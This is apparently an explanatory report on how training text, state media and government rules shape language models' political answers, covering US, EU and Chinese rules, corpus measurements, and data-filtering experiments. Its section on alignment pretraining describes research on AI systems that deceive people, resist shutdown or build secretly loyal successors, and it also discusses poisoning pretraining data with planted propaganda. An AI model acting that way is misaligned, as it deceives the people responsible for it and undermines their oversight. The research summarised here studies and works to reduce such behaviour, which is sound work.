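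Supporters of the order can point to Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 generated images of Second World War German soldiers as Black and Asian people. Google apologised and suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. An attempt to make the pictures more diverse had made them false, and a government that uses such a model for its own work has good reason to object. The order also does not regulate the private market or require any model to endorse a conservative position. A vendor can even keep a political leaning in its model if it discloses it.

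The order names only one ideology, DEI, and defines it to include concepts that are partly empirical claims, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a federal personnel officer asks a model whether employers discriminate by race. An accurate answer would mention field experiments in which American employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names. An official could read that answer as truthful or as DEI, and a vendor worried about its contract might train the model to give a vaguer one. Most vendors sell much the same model to everyone, so the change could also affect people who have nothing to do with the government.

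The two principles are defensible as a neutrality rule, but their accompanying definition leans to one side. The guidance softens this by relying on documents rather than a political test. The rule would be easier to defend if it named no ideology and required vendors to show that a model treats matched left-wing and right-wing questions alike.

By July 2026, Cheung and Wang report, the discussion in Washington had shifted towards banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that state the country. Such a ban would be based on a model's origin rather than its answers, so it would exclude even a Chinese model that gave perfectly balanced answers. It would also be hard to apply to an American product built on Chinese weights unless its maker disclosed the original model. As of August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, Washington had no legal tool for controlling published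 weights.

### The European training summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, state whether they licensed private data, and describe their web crawling, user data and synthetic data. They must also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer.

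A reader could use this list to see whether a state news agency or an exiled newspaper was a major source. It is less useful for finding out what a developer removed, because a missing site may have been banned or may have been too small to make the top 10 per cent. The template requires a general description of how the developer removed illegal content, but not of other filtering. Tilde's deletion of Russian documents about history and LGBT subjects, for instance, is public because Tilde chose to describe it.

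The summary also gives little idea of proportions, because developers report the amount of text in only three broad bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both TildeOpen and Olmo 3, although Olmo 3 trained on about three times as much text. The template also doesn't require developers to publish the instructions that human or machine raters used to decide which answers to prefer.

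If a developer publishes a model's weights and other basic information under a free and open-source licence, the Act doesn't require it to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. This exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In either case, the developer must still provide the public summary and have a copyright policy.

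The rules leave a larger gap for adapted models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Latam-GPT's 297 billion tokens are about 2 per cent of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. A team doing similar work in Europe would probably not have to provide a summary, even if it chose the new text solely to change the model's politics.

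### Comparing the three approaches

| | What the rules govern | Do they name values? | Can outsiders check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures and standard | Data and outputs of public services | Yes: the Core Socialist Values | They can test the answers, but not see the data or the official question banks |
| US order and guidance | Purchasing, with contract terms on outputs | Yes: truth-seeking and neutrality, with DEI as the named violation | Partly, from documents that vendors make public |
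| EU training summary | Disclosure of data | No | Partly: the main sources are visible, but most filtering isn't |

Of the three sets of rules, only China's require developers to discard foreign journalism because of what it might teach a model about the state, even when that journalism is legal to read. Compliance is also unusually hard for outsiders to check, even though the rules contain many numerical requirements. A researcher can write 300 sensitive questions and count how many a Chinese model refuses, but can't tell from the count whether the developer filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse, or did both.

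EU disclosure rules could help show whether Chinese developers exclude certain sites when they collect training data. A Chinese developer that offers an open-weight model in the EU must publish the same training data summary as any other developer, including a list of the most heavily scraped domains. Researchers could compare that list with the largest Chinese-language sites in a public web archive. If major Hong Kong and Taiwanese news sites were consistently missing while mainland sites of similar size appeared, that would be good evidence of such exclusion.

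## What measurements of training text show

A few developers publish their training text in full, so researchers can measure its political content directly. Because a corpus can contain billions of documents, they either classify a random sample or search for text from a known source.

A random sample can be precise even for a huge corpus. If 4 per cent of the documents lean left, a random sample of 200,000 will nearly always give a figure between 3.9 and 4.1 per cent. The larger errors come from how people or programs classify documents as left-leaning.

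Researchers can find text from a known source by checking each document's web address against a list of outlets. This is quick, but it misses copies of articles on other sites. Comparing the wording of documents catches those copies, but only if the researchers have the originals. Neither method can find text that a censor kept off the web.

### Left and right in open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the English text used to train three families of open-weight models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi, and the older Pythia. They left out code and mathematics, then sampled about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and up to 200,000 from most of the other corpora.

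Two language models, Gemma and Qwen, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the document's positions, and what it emphasised or left out. The instructions equated left with Democratic and progressive views and right with Republican and conservative ones. On that American scale, a British Conservative's defence of the National Health Service might count as left-leaning.

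| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

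Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, especially in the post-training data. But more than 90% of documents are neutral, usually because they aren't about politics. The figure for preference tuning is hard to interpret because the effect of a preference pair depends on how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one.

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It correctly identified 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. On a small set of documents from Olmo 3's corpus, it correctly identified 81 per cent of the left-leaning documents and 89 per cent of the right-leaning ones. Because the classifier missed left-leaning text more often, its results would make the corpora look less left-leaning than they are.

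False alarms are harder to rule out. The classifier gave a political label to about 14 per cent of the neutral news articles, and the test on Olmo 3's documents included no neutral ones. About 94 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled one in a hundred of those documents left-leaning, the mistakes would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning documents it found. The error rate on the whole corpus is probably well below 14 per cent, because recipes and product pages are easier to recognise as neutral than news is, but the news test doesn't measure how far below.

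As a check, the team compared the documents' web addresses with a list of American news outlets. Pages from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09 per cent of Dolma 3, and pages from right-leaning outlets 0.20 per cent. These figures are better evidence of the skew's direction than of its size, because the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and the team counted only pages that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

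### Do models take their stances from the text?

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the training text with those in the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to classify whether each document supported or opposed a policy. The score for a corpus is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of both. If 300 documents support stricter migration rules and 100 oppose them, the score is (300 − 100) ÷ 400 = 0.5.

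The team scored the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. A typical statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. The team collected 2,160 answers to each statement using varied wording and instructions, which reduces the influence of any single phrasing.

Across the eight issues, a model's scores tended to be higher where its training text's scores were higher. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with its training data, where 1 is the maximum. The weakest correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant and came from Pythia, which gave many invalid answers.

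We would expect these correlations if models pick up their politics from their training text, but they don't show that models do. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one for each issue. The four pretraining corpora also take very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match Olmo 3's corpus almost as well as Falcon's own, even though Falcon wasn't trained on Olmo 3's corpus. This means the correlations can't show that a particular corpus produced a particular model's views.

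Post-training is another possible cause, since its example answers lean the same way as the web text. The Olmo 3 base model already took the same side as the finished assistant on each issue, which points towards pretraining, but base models answer such questions erratically. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association, not a cause.

### Chinese state text in a public corpus

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues use six studies, most of them about China, to try to trace the whole path from a government's text to a chatbot's answers.

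One study began with two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese government has scripted or curated. One contains about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from central authorities, and the other about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

In the first study, the team searched for this text in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. Its Chinese portion has about 189 million documents. The team compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state articles. They scored similarity from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions) and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Suppose a state article contains 100 five-word sequences and a web page contains 400, with no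 repeats in either. If they share 40, the score is 40 ÷ √(100 × 400) = 0.2. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about that rate, but the rate was 3.3 to 24 per cent for pages that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. A model trained on this corpus therefore learns a lot about Chinese politics from text that shares the state's wording.

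Only a minority of the matching pages were reprints. Many others combined several texts on one page or repeated stock official phrases in a document about something else. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked those websites, as Tilde did with Russian state outlets, would have missed most of the matches.

In the paper's best-known comparison, about 41 times as many documents matched state-coordinated text as came from Chinese Wikipedia. This exaggerates the gap, because the team found state text by its wording, wherever it appeared, but counted Wikipedia only by its web address. When the team also searched for Wikipedia's text by wording, 0.13 per cent of the documents matched. By this fairer comparison, the state text was about 12 times as common.

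Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the second study tested the models themselves for signs that they had learned from similar text. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. It gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether the model produced something close to the rest. Versions of GPT and Claude completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

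A model could complete a phrase by guessing if official language is predictable enough. The team checked for this by counting how many different endings followed each opening in CulturaX. The state phrases had more varied endings than the ordinary ones, so they should have been harder to guess. But the completion rates don't measure how much state text the models trained on, because the team deliberately chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. A model could also have learned an official phrase from a copy on an unrelated website.

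*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's companion website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the increase may be because the team gave the newer models more explicit instructions to continue the text without commenting on it.

### Adding the scripts to a model

The third study is an experiment. The team continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter open-weight model that Meta had trained on very little Chinese, and made three versions with different Chinese text:

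- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- newspaper articles that it had not scripted, from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed

The unscripted articles and the web pages serve as controls for the effects of training on Chinese news about similar subjects and on Chinese text in general, respectively. Each version of the model then received the same short fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

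GPT-4o compared each retrained version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the new text had no effect. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect.

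The change was sometimes easy to see. The original model described China as autocratic. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, the model described China as democratic, not autocratic. The version trained on general web pages still described it as autocratic.

The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. A model that added one polite adjective to every answer could score 100 per cent. The team therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer individually, and the scripted articles again produced the most favourable answers.

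This experiment gives stronger causal evidence than a correlation does, because the team chose the training text for each version. It is less informative about commercial models. The scripted articles were the last text the model was trained on before fine-tuning, and models tend to retain recent training text better. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words, and a much longer post-training would follow. The effect weakened when the team translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. It also appeared in Llama 3.1, a newer model, so it isn't specific to Llama 2.

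The scripts also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text, and smaller in Korean. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. This difference gave the team a way to look for the same influence in models it couldn't retrain.

### Asking the same question in two languages

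If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers to hide their original language, and nine research assistants chose which answer was more favourable to its subject. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75 per cent of the time for questions about China and 53 per cent of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

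The team then tested more models with 828 questions about six countries, using language models as judges. For questions about China, the Chinese-language answer was rated more favourable than the English one in 69 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 73 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for the more capable GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English.

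*Model Audit*, another page on the companion site, reports the same pattern in all nine newer models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable one only 59 per cent of the time, but its English answers already described China's political system in the government's own terms. The test measures the difference between the two languages, so a model that is equally slanted in both will look balanced.

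Questions written by researchers can be artificial, so the fifth study used real ones. The team took 822 Chinese-language prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 similar questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. However, the team estimates that only about 1.7 per cent of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. Almost half of the political prompts it examined asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30 per cent asked for information or an opinion.

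The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language. It used this condition because a government has less influence over a language that many people use elsewhere. Spanish training text can come from dozens of countries, but most Turkmen training text probably comes from Turkmenistan or is about it. The team asked about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores.

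The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as the English ones or less so. The pattern mostly held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the language of comparison. It did not appear for questions about the United States and China, so the cause isn't just that some languages produce more positive answers about everything.

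*Cross-National Audit* repeats the comparison with newer models and finds the same relationship. Unlike the original study, it excludes questions that a model refused in either language. The exclusion matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused about a third of the questions, but hardly at all for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 per cent.

### What the six studies leave open

For the freest countries, answers in the local language are no kinder to the country than answers in English. This is evidence against the possible objection that people write more kindly about their own country than foreigners do, which should also make answers in Danish or Norwegian kinder to those countries.

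Censorship is a more serious alternative explanation. If critics can't publish, the remaining text will be friendlier to the government even if no state articles enter the corpus. The 37-country comparison can't separate this effect from that of state-written news. Waight and colleagues treat both as forms of state media control, which is reasonable, but the difference matters to a developer because deleting state articles would reduce the government's share of the text without adding the criticism that censorship kept from being published.

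Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all six together. They add that their two collections capture only part of the Chinese state's influence on the media, so the 1.64 per cent figure is probably too low. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with a copy trained without state text. The argument for influence on commercial models therefore rests on combining an experiment on a small model with indirect evidence from large ones. I would be surprised if state media had no effect on commercial models, but the studies don't show how large the effect is.

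### State media around the world

China's share of the problem is easier to judge when compared with other countries'. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. They took web addresses for outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control the media, and matched them to pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora for training language models. FineWeb covers English from 2013 to 2025, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages up to 2024.

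"State media" here includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, so the team separates independent outlets from controlled ones. Multiplying the first two figures in each row of the table gives the controlled outlets' share of all pages in that language.

| Language | Pages from state media | Part of these from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
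|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media's share of pages is highest mainly in languages with little other text online. Russian and Chinese have much more, so state media supply only 1.0 per cent of Russian pages and 0.2 per cent of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora, and Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. This method would miss copies on other sites, which made up most of the matches in CulturaX.

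A high figure doesn't always mean that a lot of text favours the local government. For example, the database now classes the American agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled, so "controlled" text in Uyghur may not support Beijing.

Between 2013 and 2025, controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose slightly, from about 0.14 to about 0.18 per cent. Their share of English state-media pages rose much more, from 39 to 93 per cent, mainly because independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22 to about 0.01 per cent of English pages. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent.

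Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers that blocked web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. An earlier shift, in 2016, occurred because the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The team applied its 2025 ratings to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 per cent.

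These percentages use all web pages as the total, including shops and recipes. State media's share of news would be higher, and news probably matters more when someone asks a model about a war or a border. In the collection's example from the war in Ukraine, one part of the analysis used about 216,000 English-language articles from controlled Russian outlets and about 4,000 from controlled Ukrainian ones. A Russian article described Crimea as having "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian one described it as annexed by Russia. These counts exclude Ukraine's private newspapers and the rest of the English-language press, so the mix in a model's training data would be less lopsided than 50 to 1.

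State media can also affect answers without entering the training data, because many chatbots search for documents before they reply. Li and colleagues gave four older models state-media articles on 251 disputed territories. Articles from a country's outlets moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when they were in English and aimed at foreigners. In eight of the 16 tests, the articles also made the English answers agree less with Wikipedia about who holds the territory, while agreement stayed the same in six and improved in two.

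### Shaping a model without training it

Orvia, the invented country that claims the Karsa valley, could therefore influence foreign models without building its own. If its ministry published thousands of free articles in English and Telandic and let crawlers collect them, Telandic developers could train a model that favoured Orvia, even if they wanted the opposite.

This kind of influence can be unintentional. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, Waight and colleagues report no evidence that governments have so far tried to influence language models this way, though they expect governments to try. A state may publish propaganda only for its own citizens, and foreign developers may collect it because it is free. Any institution that publishes enough consistent text could have a similar effect. The team found signs of this with official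 vaccine schedules, where the influence may well be useful.

People without a website can also add text to pretraining data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 0.13 per cent of documents could contain text that outsiders added to other people's pages and that survived crawling and filtering. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large corpus.

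A developer who does no political filtering still accepts the mix of text that governments, publishers and crawlers have produced. If a company building a Belarusian model keeps everything, nearly 5 per cent of its web pages will come from controlled outlets. If it removes those outlets, it loses scarce Belarusian text, and the model may write the language less well. The company could instead pay independent newsrooms for their archives, which would improve the balance without deleting anything. It would still have to decide which newsrooms to pay and how often to repeat their articles in training.

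## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Researchers can find out what a piece of training text does to a model by training two models that differ only in whether their data included it. Waight and colleagues came close to this when they trained a finished Llama model further on scripted news, but outsiders can't inspect the text Meta had already trained it on. Other teams control every document by training small models from scratch. Most of their experiments concern how AI systems behave or what dangerous knowledge they have, so applying the results to politics requires a further inference.

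### Text about AI systems

The web contains many accounts, from novels to research papers, of AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model trained on them might learn that AIs behave this way, then do the same when a prompt addresses it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the AI.

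The team tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The four main models differed in what this text contained about AI:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other non-human minds. The blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining data. The team filled the gap by repeating documents it had kept.
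- **Bad examples added:** the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the misaligned option. These made up about 1 per cent of the tokens.
- **Good examples added:** the unfiltered text plus about the same amount of synthetic text in which the AI takes the aligned option.

Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents, which include news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each document also explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

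The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the model's own. The team had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

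The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The models in the last four rows were given the synthetic documents only late in training, either during midtraining or in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end.

| Model | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After SFT and DPO, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
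| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Good examples in the extra stage only | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Bad examples in the extra stage only | 74% | 68% | 46% |

Adding examples of good AI behaviour worked much better than removing text about AI. The examples show the model directly how an AI should behave, whereas a model trained on almost no text about AI has little information about this. The effect also carried over to the held-out questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. But these questions were a fairly easy test of generalisation, because the same language model wrote both sets, in the same format and about similar risks, such as deception and power-seeking.

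The benefit of filtering is less certain. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned answer 50 per cent of the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the team asked every question with the answers in both orders. The unfiltered model was close to that, at 45 per cent, and it favoured one position more strongly than any other base model. Some of the gap between 45 and 31 per cent may therefore come from erratic answers rather than a more negative view of AI, though erratic answers can't explain a fall to 9 per cent.

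The good examples had a fairly narrow effect. On personality tests, they lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but made little difference to broad traits such as agreeableness. Fiction also worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The team rewrote out-of-copyright novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a kind and steadfast AI companion, but perhaps too little of the text was about the AI.

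The models given good examples scored slightly lower on general ability. After post-training, the average score on seven general tests was 49 per cent for the unfiltered model, 45 per cent for the model given good examples throughout, and 47 per cent for the two given them late.

The late additions are the easiest to copy because a developer can apply them to an existing base model. The extra stage used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount in the full run, and left the finished model at 15 per cent. Which stage is best is less clear. Adding good examples in midtraining alone left the finished model at 24 per cent, worse than adding them earlier or later, and there is no obvious reason why.

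Each result comes from a single training run, because a run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The error bars show how much the answers varied with the wording of the prompt, not how much they would vary between training runs. I would trust the large differences in the table but be wary of the small ones.

### Bad examples and a better model

All the models went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million example conversations, then DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. The good examples still helped afterwards, but less than before. Surprisingly, the model that trained on the bad examples throughout chose the misaligned answer less often than the unfiltered model (27 against 35 per cent). The same was true on the held-out questions (19 against 29 per cent) and with a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless (21 against 34 per cent).

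Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. That fits some earlier work on toxic text, but it doesn't explain why bad examples made the finished model worse when they came late. In the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model with bad examples throughout also began making far fewer misaligned choices, although the share of bad documents in its data hadn't changed. The team found no error in its set-up that would explain this. With one run per model, it could also be chance.

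A base model's leaning may not predict the finished model's. If a ministry tested its base model, liked the answers and then applied someone else's post-training data, the finished model could answer quite differently.

A model can also do well on this test without training on the synthetic documents. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant, which never saw them, chose the misaligned answer 15 per cent of the time. It was pretrained on more text and had more extensive post-training than the experimental models.

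### Removing knowledge of weapons

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic. The team used a classifier to score documents for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those that scored above a threshold. It then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered documents and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

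Filtering the pretraining text reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would score 25 per cent, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary science, code and prose didn't drop significantly. This is a promising result, but the unfiltered model knew very little about weapons, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the same filter would reduce the score of a model that answered most of the questions correctly.

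The team tested several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, just ahead of a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, at 0.94. But when the team used Claude as a second check on the smaller model's choices, the filter stopped working, and the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents didn't resemble real web pages. Anyone who tests a political filter on tidy, machine-written propaganda could make the same mistake.

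### Where to set the threshold

A classifier usually gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which documents are removed. Lowering the threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more of the useful text.

Suppose Orvia's developers want to remove every mention of the 1974 ruling on the Karsa valley from a collection of 1 million documents, 1,000 of which mention it. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

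| Remove documents scoring above | Documents on the ruling removed | Documents on the ruling missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 2,700 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 10 | 48,510 |

A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents it catches, and its precision is the share of removed documents that really were unwanted. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 raises recall from 60 to 99 per cent but reduces precision from 75 to 2 per cent. The last step, from 0.5 to 0.1, loses the most harmless documents for each additional unwanted one caught. It catches 90 more documents about the ruling and loses another 45,810 harmless ones, or about 500 for each.

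Those harmless documents would mostly be pages that resemble the target, such as histories of Teland, articles about other border disputes and explanations of how tribunals work. Chen and colleagues found the same with weapons. When the filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

A model might still learn the ruling from the ten documents that get through if their accounts are clear, particularly when the developers repeat those pages for their quality. But to remove those ten as well, the developers would have to discard a large part of what the corpus contains about their own region.

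### Removing words instead of documents

Removing only the offending words can lose less. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models from scratch, at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to exclude medical knowledge but keep knowledge of biology.

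The classifier scored each token in context, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. In one version, the medical words stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. If one sentence of a footballer's biography covered the tribunal's ruling, this kind of filter could remove that sentence and keep the rest.

For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. It also became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text could have matched the model trained with blanked-out words on medical text using about 1/7,000 of the computing, and the document-filtered model using about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

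Models learn even from short fragments of text. Radford saw this with GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on English web pages, which picked up some French from phrases quoted on those pages.

The filtered models usually made things up rather than admitting that they knew no medicine. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A model that has never seen the Karsa ruling might also invent one, perhaps in Teland's favour. A government that wants the model to give no answer about the ruling would therefore also need to train it to refuse.

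After a little training on refusals, the model with blanked-out words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes refusal easy to learn because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing between branches of medicine. Similarly, if Orvia removed everything about Teland from the training data, it could probably teach its model to refuse questions about Teland, but the model might struggle to distinguish questions about the tribunal from questions about Telandic cooking.

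The researchers also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate if the model is large enough to learn everything else from the remaining text, but it still makes the model somewhat worse at other subjects.

### What filtering left in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried something similar on a very large open-weight model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing the model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the released model and 33.3 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

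According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security-related material from the new model's midtraining data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept the general coding tasks. The experiment did not involve pretraining from scratch, since the launch post on Moonshot's Kimi site describes the model as a post-trained version of K3. K3's original pretraining text therefore still contributed whatever it had taught the model about security.

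Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The cuts prevented 9.5 points of that rise, or about a sixth. The remaining 47.7 points probably came from general improvement at programming, since understanding software well makes it easier to work out how to break it.

Filtering should be better at removing an isolated fact than a skill, because a model can't infer what a tribunal decided in 1974 from its knowledge of grammar and geography. I expect filtering to be worst at removing an opinion that follows from facts the model still has. A model trained on no arguments against a war could still construct one from casualty figures and a general knowledge of ethics.

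### Rewriting and tagging

Developers can also keep the unwanted text but change how it is presented. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a Llama model rewrite the moderately harmful ones with more context and explanation. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those dialogues as articles about the ethics of the subject. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests as the team added each kind of text. The team measured compliance after safety training and brief further training on school mathematics.

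| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above and refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The above and moral education | 20.0% |

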